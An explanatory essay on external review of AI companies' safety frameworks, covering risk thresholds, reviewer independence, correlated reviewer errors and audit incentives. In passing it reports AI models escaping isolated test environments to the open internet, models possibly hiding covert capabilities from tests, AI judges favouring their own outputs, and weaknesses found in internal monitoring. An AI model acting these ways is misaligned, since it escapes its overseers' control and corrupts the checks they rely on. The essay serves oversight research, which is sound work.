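# Independent External Review of AI Safety Frameworks: What Makes It Credible

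## What an external review of a safety framework examines

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are their written rules for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from those models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports twelve published frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance.

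An external review is an assessment by people outside the company. The case for it begins with the fact that the company holds most of the relevant evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone is not enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. They add that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework," given the record of that approach in other industries. Leading developers now accept the point at least in principle. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

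### From framework to risk report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, is a useful example of a framework. It sets four thresholds, levels of ability or use at which a model calls for stronger protection. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Another covers novel weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists. A third covers models with enough trust and access inside important institutions to commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or that have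 helped double the pace of AI progress.

The safeguards depend on the thresholds. To prevent misuse of its models for known types of weapon, Anthropic plans to keep running classifiers (separate AI models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), with exemptions for trusted users, and to pay outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. According to GovAI, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

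The policy gives less detail about tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so readers learn about the tests mainly from later reporting. One widely used test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot difficult laboratory procedures. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

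The final part of a framework is its decision rules. At Anthropic, specialists draft the assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether it is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterward. They must approve it only when the argument relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses different terms, including High and Critical for its two thresholds, but describes a similar process. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, so in both companies the executives who run the business also make the final decision on safety.

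A company applies the rules in its framework when it writes a risk report, which uses evidence to argue how large the risk from its models is. Anthropic's policy calls for a report every three to six months. Each covers the threats considered, the test results, the safeguards in place, the risk that remains after those safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify that remaining risk. The public version may omit sensitive material, but Anthropic commits to noting each omission.

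### Three questions about one set of rules

In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" threat actors to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the risk report that followed, Anthropic concluded that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The chats in the article's headline are a further problem because the filters are among the safeguards the framework relies on.

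An adequacy review assesses whether the framework is good enough, which here means whether the threshold is in the right place. Anthropic (2026) said the change was meant to better track the threat it was concerned about, and testers could reasonably disagree about what "significantly help" means. A reviewer might still object that a model can now give a weapons team real assistance and stay below the threshold. Outsiders can do part of this review from public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal audit. It also found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance, which leaves outsiders with less to assess.

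In a compliance review, the reviewer checks whether the company follows its framework or the law. For the contractor chats, the reviewer would need to establish whether the contractors fell under the exemption for trusted users, who approved switching the filters off, and whether Anthropic reported the change as its policy requires. The reviewer must also decide which document to check against, because Anthropic addresses legal requirements in a separate compliance framework. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin considers that framework weaker because it has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Compliance with the legal framework would therefore not establish that Anthropic had complied with its voluntary one.

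In a claims review, the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports what the company says about risk. Here, Anthropic claims that none of its models can yet substitute for the scarce specialist. A reviewer would want to know which tests Anthropic ran, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, and how well a score on laboratory questions predicts success in a laboratory. A reviewer can accept a conclusion but fault the support for it, as METR did in October 2026 when it agreed that the risk from misaligned Anthropic models was low but questioned the company's methods.

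A pass on any one of these questions leaves the other two open. Strong evidence that the models cannot substitute for an expert would not show that substitution is the right place for the line, or that the filters were running. Likewise, a company can comply fully with a rule that is too weak. A failure on one question, however, can affect the answer to another. If an estimate of the remaining risk assumes working filters, a breach that left conversations unfiltered is evidence against the estimate. Other breaches matter much less. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of certain tests, and it judged the effect on safety to be minimal. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Because this removed the compliance problem by changing the rule, reviewers should ask again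 whether the rule is adequate.

Anthropic's policy provides for two of the three reviews. Roughly once a year, an outside party checks whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." External reviewers of risk reports assess the evidence, reasoning and redactions. Changes to the thresholds go through the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust, but not through an outside reviewer.

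Even the claims review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. The Trust can request one, though it had not done so when The Next Web published its article. Otherwise, a review is required only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the threshold for automated research. That judgment is open to dispute. After METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR's review without any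 such finding, so it has so far done more than it was required to do.

### Who does the checking

Several kinds of checking already exist, and they differ in what they can reveal about a problem like the missing filters.

Internal audit is a function within the company that examines governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. It has existed as a discipline since the 1930s and is now standard at listed companies (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). By design, internal auditors have unrestricted access to company information, so they are well placed to discover that a filter is off. Internal audit is more formal than a critique by colleagues, such as the one two Anthropic employees wrote of the company's first trial risk report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published that critique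 alongside a separate review by METR in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

A paid contractor brings outside staff and specialist skills, usually within a scope the client has agreed to. Ideally, a reviewer would gain or lose nothing from the result. No current organization meets that ideal, so the practical question is how close a given reviewer comes to it.

Government testers have public authority and, in some areas, classified knowledge, but so far they have mostly tested models and products rather than frameworks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. Such results are relevant to a company's claims about its safeguards. OpenAI describes the arrangement as voluntary, and a company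 can refuse. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

In certification, an outside body attests that a company's controls meet a published standard. AI companies hold security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that such assurance covers compliance with safety frameworks. A valid security certificate would therefore probably not reveal that a bioweapon filter had been off for millions of conversations.

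The main outside reviewers at the end of 2026 are these:

- METR has six employees inside Anthropic, with access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It is also assessing alignment and monitoring at OpenAI.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.
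- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- Faculty, a British AI company that belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, is arranging to run model evaluations and adversarial tests for Anthropic.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, while Goodfire analyzes the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
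- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models on behalf of their governments.

### External and independent are different things

External reviewers work outside the organization they review, but they are independent only if they can reach any conclusion without harming their own interests. An outside consultant who hopes for another contract has something to lose, whereas an internal auditor who reports directly to the board may be freer to criticize the managers under review. One useful way to assess independence is to identify the reviewer's stake, meaning anything they gain or lose depending on what the review finds. This is most obviously money, but also includes future work, continued access, friendships and reputation.

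On this broad definition, every reviewer of Anthropic has some stake, though the kind and size vary greatly. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR, by the same account, takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and public money. SecureBio has a stake in its own methods. *SecureBio*, an online guide to the organization's work with Anthropic, lists several tests that SecureBio co-developed and Anthropic used to assess Claude Mythos Preview. If the August chapter relies on the same tests, SecureBio is partly reviewing its own work.

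Personal ties are harder to measure. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and concludes that it cannot be a meaningful check. That conclusion seems too strong, since METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's methods. But friendship could also affect what a reviewer chooses not to pursue, which readers cannot see. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or family, romantic or household ties to its staff, and it disfavors teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. It does not rule out ordinary friendships or partial dependence.

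### What a credible review requires

An outside team checking whether Anthropic's models really fall short of the new weapons threshold would need to have little stake in the answer. It would also need access to both the test records and the people who produced them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people.

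The team would also need a sound method and the freedom to depart from the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics and criteria rather than only validate the company's chosen approach. Otherwise, a review might confirm that Anthropic scored its virology questions correctly without establishing whether those questions measure the danger.

Reviewers of the same company can differ in their freedom to publish. METR can release its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can redact particular information. SecureBio, whose work bears most directly on the weapons claim, still needs approval, which in effect gives Anthropic a veto over publication. NDTV reports that the company will consider looser terms once the review is complete. As long as a company has a veto, readers of a favorable review cannot know whether an unfavorable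 one would have been published.

The remaining requirement is that reviewers be accountable. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. There is also no established system of accreditation, in which an outside body recognizes a reviewer as competent and independent. Until there is one, the public has to judge reviewers largely by reputation, and may find it hard to tell a careless review with a plausible conclusion from a careful one.

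## Why validation from a single research process is weak evidence

Companies usually check their risk reports before outsiders read them. This is internal validation, in which the makers of a method test it themselves, or test it on the data and assumptions they used to make it. In external validation, other people test the method on other data, using criteria they chose themselves. A company would be negligent to skip internal validation, but staff who share an assumption will rarely catch the mistakes that follow from it. Those mistakes are therefore especially likely to reach the published report.

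### How a process can confirm itself

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows where such a mistake could go unnoticed. Its section on misalignment, roughly the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, rests on a series of claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to plan or act without leaving visible signs. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the evidence is that models did badly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize a test and hide them. Anthropic lists this concern among the report's limitations and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities did.

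A research process can confirm its own assumptions without any misconduct. Suppose a team believes that a dangerous model would reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. The team writes a framework that defines danger in those terms, chooses tests that search the reasoning, runs them correctly and finds nothing alarming. It then concludes that the framework works. The team carried out each step competently, but the results would have looked the same if its belief were false. If the team also used an AI model to draft the framework, write the tests and grade the answers, the model's assumptions could enter at every stage without anyone choosing them.

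Reusing data can also hide a flaw. If a team adjusts a filter until it blocks all 200 of its sample attacks, the team learns almost nothing new from a score of 200 out of 200 on that sample. The score measures how well the team fitted the filter to those attacks, but future attackers will use different ones.

Setting criteria after seeing the results has a similar effect, because the team already knows which criteria its model would meet. Anthropic introduced its new threshold for novel weapons shortly before reporting that its models fell below it. The new threshold may well be better than the old one, but a reader cannot easily tell whether Anthropic changed it for that reason or because the change was convenient. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold that its model has technically crossed if the crossing seems harmless.

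Teams also tend to check results more closely when they dislike them. Suppose that 100 test results include ten false alarms and ten false reassurances. If the team rechecks only the alarming results, it will correct the false alarms and leave every false reassurance in place. The report will then make the system look safer than the evidence supports, even though each correction was right. Internal surveys, such as Anthropic's survey of 16 of its own staff, can be distorted in the same way if the company follows up only with people who gave worrying answers.

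The people who write a report often brief its reviewers too. They explain which threats matter and why the tests are suitable, and a reviewer with little time may adopt their view. Briefed reviewers can still criticize the report, however. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, and METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

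### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose that two reviewers each miss a certain flaw with probability *p*. The correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0 if one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same things. The probability that both miss the flaw is then:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the overlap that comes from shared causes, such as the same training or briefing. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For two events with the same probability p, *r* is the amount by which their joint probability exceeds p², divided by p(1 − p).

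If two reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw, both will miss it 1% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5.5% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, once one reviewer has missed the flaw, the chance that the other also misses it is 55% rather than 10%.

For more than two reviewers, pairwise correlation is not enough and the calculation needs a further assumption. A simple one is that in a fraction *r* of cases a shared cause decides the outcome for everybody, while in the rest each reviewer errs alone. The chance that all *n* reviewers miss the flaw is then r·p + (1 − r)·pⁿ, which gives these results when each reviewer misses one flaw in ten:

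| Correlation | Two reviewers all miss | Five reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 8.0% |

If reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, adding three reviewers of the same kind reduces the risk that all of them miss a flaw by only half a percentage point. Adding a hundred more would not bring it below 5%. A weaker reviewer who misses four flaws in ten, but for reasons unrelated to the first reviewer's, would bring the risk that both miss a flaw down to 4%. It can therefore make sense to choose an outsider who is less expert in the company's methods over another specialist who learned them from the same people.

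We can use the same numbers to calculate how much a favorable review should reassure a reader. Suppose a report has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw, and reviewers never raise false alarms. After one clean review, the chance falls to about 4.1%. A second clean review lowers it to about 0.4% if the reviewers are independent, but only to 2.3% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The second review still helps in the correlated case, but far less than a reader who only counts reviewers might assume.

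Measuring *r* for safety reviews is hard because it requires knowing which flaws everybody missed. Better evidence comes from fields where researchers could count the errors afterward.

### Separate teams with the same mistakes

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the programs vote on each answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In their experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass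 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, two or more programs failed together. The test statistic in the paper implies that this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently, so shared failures were roughly ten times as common as expected. More than half of them involved at least three programs, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

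Distance between the teams did not prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of those inputs too. Chance alone would be expected to produce less than one shared failure between the two. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59. This pair is extreme, and many others had no failures in common, but nobody could have known beforehand which pair they were getting.

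Some of the shared mistakes were simple oversights. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that ordinary testing removes the slips that only one person makes and leaves the misconceptions that many people share. If the same is true of risk reports, a thorough internal review would leave fewer errors, but those would be harder for similar reviewers to find.

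The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it was useless. Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. The question is relevant again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again generating many versions from a single specification.

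In a safety review, the framework serves as the specification, and it may be the weakest point. Knight and Leveson used a specification from an earlier experiment that had exposed its ambiguities, and they did not think it caused the shared faults. Safety frameworks have rarely been tested in this way, and reviews that check a company against the same framework will share its flaws.

### When developers test their own tools

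In medicine, a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed worse in an external test than its developer had reported. Epic, which supplies record systems to hospitals, sells the model to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center. The main measure was the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the external test found 0.63. At the alert level studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

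Much of the gap may come from a decision about timing. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the result rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. A warning is much less useful by then, because doctors may already be treating the patient. Both figures can be accurate, but only the lower one measures how well the model predicts sepsis before it begins, which is what a hospital would want to know. An internal team that repeated the developer's calculation would have kept getting the same result.

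*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) found that tools for predicting whether someone will offend appeared more accurate in studies by their designers than in independent studies. The paper examined nine tools used by psychiatrists, prisons and courts, drawing on 83 studies that covered 104 samples and 30,165 people. It measured accuracy with an odds ratio: the odds that a tool flags a person who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags a person who does not. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones.

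The finding is tentative. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. The difference was no longer clearly significant once the researchers accounted for the type of offense and the age and ethnicity of the people assessed, and it largely disappeared when they grouped medium-risk people with low-risk rather than high-risk people. The cause is also uncertain. Designers may leave disappointing results unpublished, but they may also train their assessors better or use the tool on the kind of people it was made for. If the choice of people explains the difference, the higher figure would be genuine but still misleading for a prison with a different population.

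Singh and colleagues discuss three earlier reviews of whether designers report better results for their own tools than other researchers do. One found that they do, and two found no difference. Of those two, one was written by designers of two of the tools and the other by a student working under designers of other tools. Singh and colleagues criticize both on statistical grounds, so the link between who wrote them and what they found may be a coincidence. Readers of the original studies had little chance to judge for themselves, because none of the 25 studies co-written by a tool's designer or translator disclosed the conflict.

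### AI models as reviewers

AI models can read an entire risk report in minutes, and a company can run as many as it likes, but their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models picked the same answer when both were wrong. Models agreed much more often than they would if their errors were unrelated, and more accurate models agreed more often. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Choosing a reviewer from another developer therefore does not guarantee a different view, and waiting for better models may not help.

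Forecasting shows a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. Human forecasters typically show correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Forecasting errors differ from missed flaws, so the numbers do not transfer directly. If they did, two AI reviewers who each missed one flaw in ten would both miss a given flaw 7.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% for two people with a correlation of 0.2.

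Having several AI models vote does little to help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. This suggests that it is better to investigate an objection from any one AI reviewer, even if the others disagree, than to go with the majority. Doing so produces more false alarms, and someone outside the group of models must be able to tell which objections are sound.

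Models may also favor their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries to ones that people considered equally good, and the preference grew as the researchers trained a model to recognize its own writing. Those models are old, and judging a summary is much simpler than judging a safety argument. Still, a company should measure this bias before it relies on a model to review text the model helped to write.

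This is already a practical concern at Anthropic. The Next Web reported that Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into the company's main codebases. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Opus 4.8 reviews proposed code changes, Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6 monitor what Claude does inside the company, and Claude Mythos checks whether training tasks reward a model for seeking power. People examine some of what the monitors flag. But all these models come from one developer and probably share much of their training, so a blind spot in one could easily recur in the others.

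### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section of the August report before publication. It gave the model access to many internal Slack channels, confidential documents and the company's code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew, or redacted too much of it. The review took 24 minutes and begins by acknowledging the conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models."

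Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the fullest account of the verdict. Claude judged the section an honest and broadly faithful account of what Anthropic believed internally, and found no statement that it thought the authors knew to be false. It also made three criticisms:

- The draft relied on a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data, without discussing that the mechanism had failed repeatedly. Some evaluations had leaked into the training data, according to The Next Web.
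- Anthropic had redacted all details of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative of the period, although a summary without the sensitive parts seemed possible.
- In Claude's view, the rise in the risk rating from "very low" to "low" owed more to other developers' systems than to Anthropic's own.

Anthropic called the criticisms legitimate and added qualifications to the section. It considered the third somewhat overstated, because incidents with its own systems had also contributed to the uncertainty. It acknowledged that the first two deserved more detail than it had time to add.

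The exercise produced information that an outsider would have struggled to get. The leak of evaluations into training matters because a model may pass a test it has already seen without having the quality the test is meant to measure. Readers also learned that a redaction concealed an important incident and that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. The company would not have published any of this if it had wanted only praise.

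The review is limited by the question Anthropic asked, because a report can faithfully state what a company believes even when the belief is wrong. Anthropic's February report shows this in another area, biological weapons. The bioweapon filters on the contractor chats were already off at the time. The setting that disabled them also disabled the record of flagged conversations, and the report did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. A reviewer comparing the report with the company's internal beliefs could still have found it entirely faithful. Anthropic has since changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low."

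Claude's verdict on the overall risk is harder to use. Claude considered "low" defensible and said the arguments might support an even lower rating, but noted that they depend on current models' limited ability to escape oversight. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the same section for METR. It is a poor comparison, however, because Claude could search the company's records, whereas the METR reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight." A review by an outsider with Claude's access would have been a far more informative comparison.

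Anthropic could learn more by measuring how often Claude misses errors. Staff could insert known errors into a draft, such as an exaggerated test result or an omitted incident, and count how many Claude finds. They could also give the same draft to outside experts and see whether the experts and Claude overlook the same errors. These tests would provide estimates of *p* and *r*. Running the existing review another hundred times would not, because copies of one model with the same instructions tend to repeat its mistakes.

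### What insiders do better

The best argument for internal validation is that insiders know their own systems better. A METR staff member who tried to find ways around Anthropic's internal monitoring discovered several new weaknesses, but Mowshowitz reports that none was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic also found the missing filters itself, after they had been off for eleven months, and disclosed the problem. Insiders are not always overconfident, either. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had estimated.

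Insiders can also correct a problem before it does harm and repeat a check whenever the system changes. After several Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents again, which is a useful sign that it worked, at least for incidents of that kind. It found no others of similar or greater severity. Few outside reviewers could afford work on this scale or get permission for it.

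Even a large search may still be limited by the tool that performs it. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversations on the unfiltered platforms for misuse. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged conversations shows how many flags were false alarms, but someone would have to read a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many dangerous conversations the scan missed.

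Internal teams can make their results more convincing by fixing and publishing their criteria in advance, so that the company can no longer choose the passing threshold after seeing the score. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers register studies of risk tools before carrying them out, which also makes unpublished failures easier to notice. Registration cannot show that the threshold was set correctly, however, and a company can still announce a new one.

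A separate team helps catch errors that come from haste or from attachment to one's own work. The two employees who reviewed the trial risk report by Bowman and colleagues were not among its main authors, so they could challenge an argument they had not written. But they worked for the same employer as the main authors and had probably learned about the risks from the same colleagues and documents. The 27 programmers had less in common, yet many of their programs failed on the same inputs.

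A filter may work only on the examples used to build it. The remedy is to test it on held-out data, meaning cases that its developers do not see while they work on it. Mowshowitz applies this idea to the threats in Anthropic's report, where the company considers eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. He thinks this would be much better evidence about unexpected dangers if the eight were a held-out set that Anthropic had not prepared for. Instead, the company chose the list and then wrote the answers. Internal staff could withhold some threats from the people who design the safeguards, but they would draw them from the same stock of ideas. The leaked evaluations also show that data stays held out only as long as the mechanism protecting it works. An outside group that kept its own test cases on its own computers would avoid both problems.

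Knight and Leveson point to a more systematic approach from hardware engineering, where designers look for causes that could make several components fail together and change the design to remove them. A company could do the same with its safety checks by listing what they share, such as the underlying AI model, the list of threats, and the person who briefs the reviewers, and then varying those things. It could vary nearly all of them using its own staff, but those reviewers would still have a stake in the company's success.

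## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

An outside reviewer can have as large a stake in a company's success as the company's own staff. If the company chooses and pays the reviewer and decides whether to renew the contract, the reviewer has a reason to avoid finding or reporting problems, and may do this without noticing.

### What an honest finding costs

Suppose a reviewer discovers that a risk report overstates how well the company's filters work. If the reviewer says so, the company will hire someone else next time, and the reviewer will lose $10 million in future fees. If the reviewer passes the report and the truth comes out later, lawsuits and lost clients will cost the reviewer $50 million. A reviewer who cares only about money will therefore report the problem only if the chance of exposure is above 20%, which is $10 million divided by $50 million. At a 5% chance, a false pass has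 an expected cost of $2.5 million, so the reviewer will keep quiet. At 25%, the expected cost rises to $12.5 million, which is more than the lost fees, so the reviewer will report the problem.

A reform can change any of the three numbers. If the company has no say over future fees, the reviewer loses nothing by reporting the flaw, so even a small chance of exposure makes reporting it the better financial choice. Larger penalties also help, but only up to the value of what the reviewer owns. A firm with $20 million in assets cannot lose $50 million, so reporting is the better financial choice for that firm only if the chance of exposure is above 50%.

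In AI safety, the chance that a careless review will be exposed may be low. Outsiders can rarely repeat a confidential review, and a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster will most likely not cause one, so a reviewer who carelessly passes it will seem to have judged well.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the report is wrong. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied what happens when people are trying to be accurate. Participants estimated the value of a company for sale, some on behalf of the buyer and others on behalf of the seller. Those working for the seller gave higher values. They still did so when participants were asked for private estimates and paid for accuracy, which removed any reason to please the client. Participants seem to have believed their own biased estimates.

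Professional training does not remove the effect. In a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe giving five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the largest accounting firms. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, even though the client was imaginary and no money depended on the answer. In a real audit, colleagues and supervisors can catch mistakes, but having a real client could strengthen the bias.

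If bias works this way, penalties will do little to reduce it, because people do not fear punishment for a conclusion they sincerely hold. The risk is greatest where evidence is open to interpretation, as much of it is in safety reports. A reviewer deciding whether a model "significantly helps" a weapons team can favor the client slightly in each judgment without ever writing anything that feels false.

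Disclosing the conflict is a weak remedy and can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

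### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different incentives produce more honest reviews comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires industrial plants that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

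They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, plants went on hiring their own auditors. In the other, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements soon afterward, a procedure known as back-checking.
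- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, where an auditor might put an invented number. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

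The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. The heaviest polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report, made the largest cuts. The drop in emissions is the most important result for safety because it shows that honest reviews changed what the plants did.

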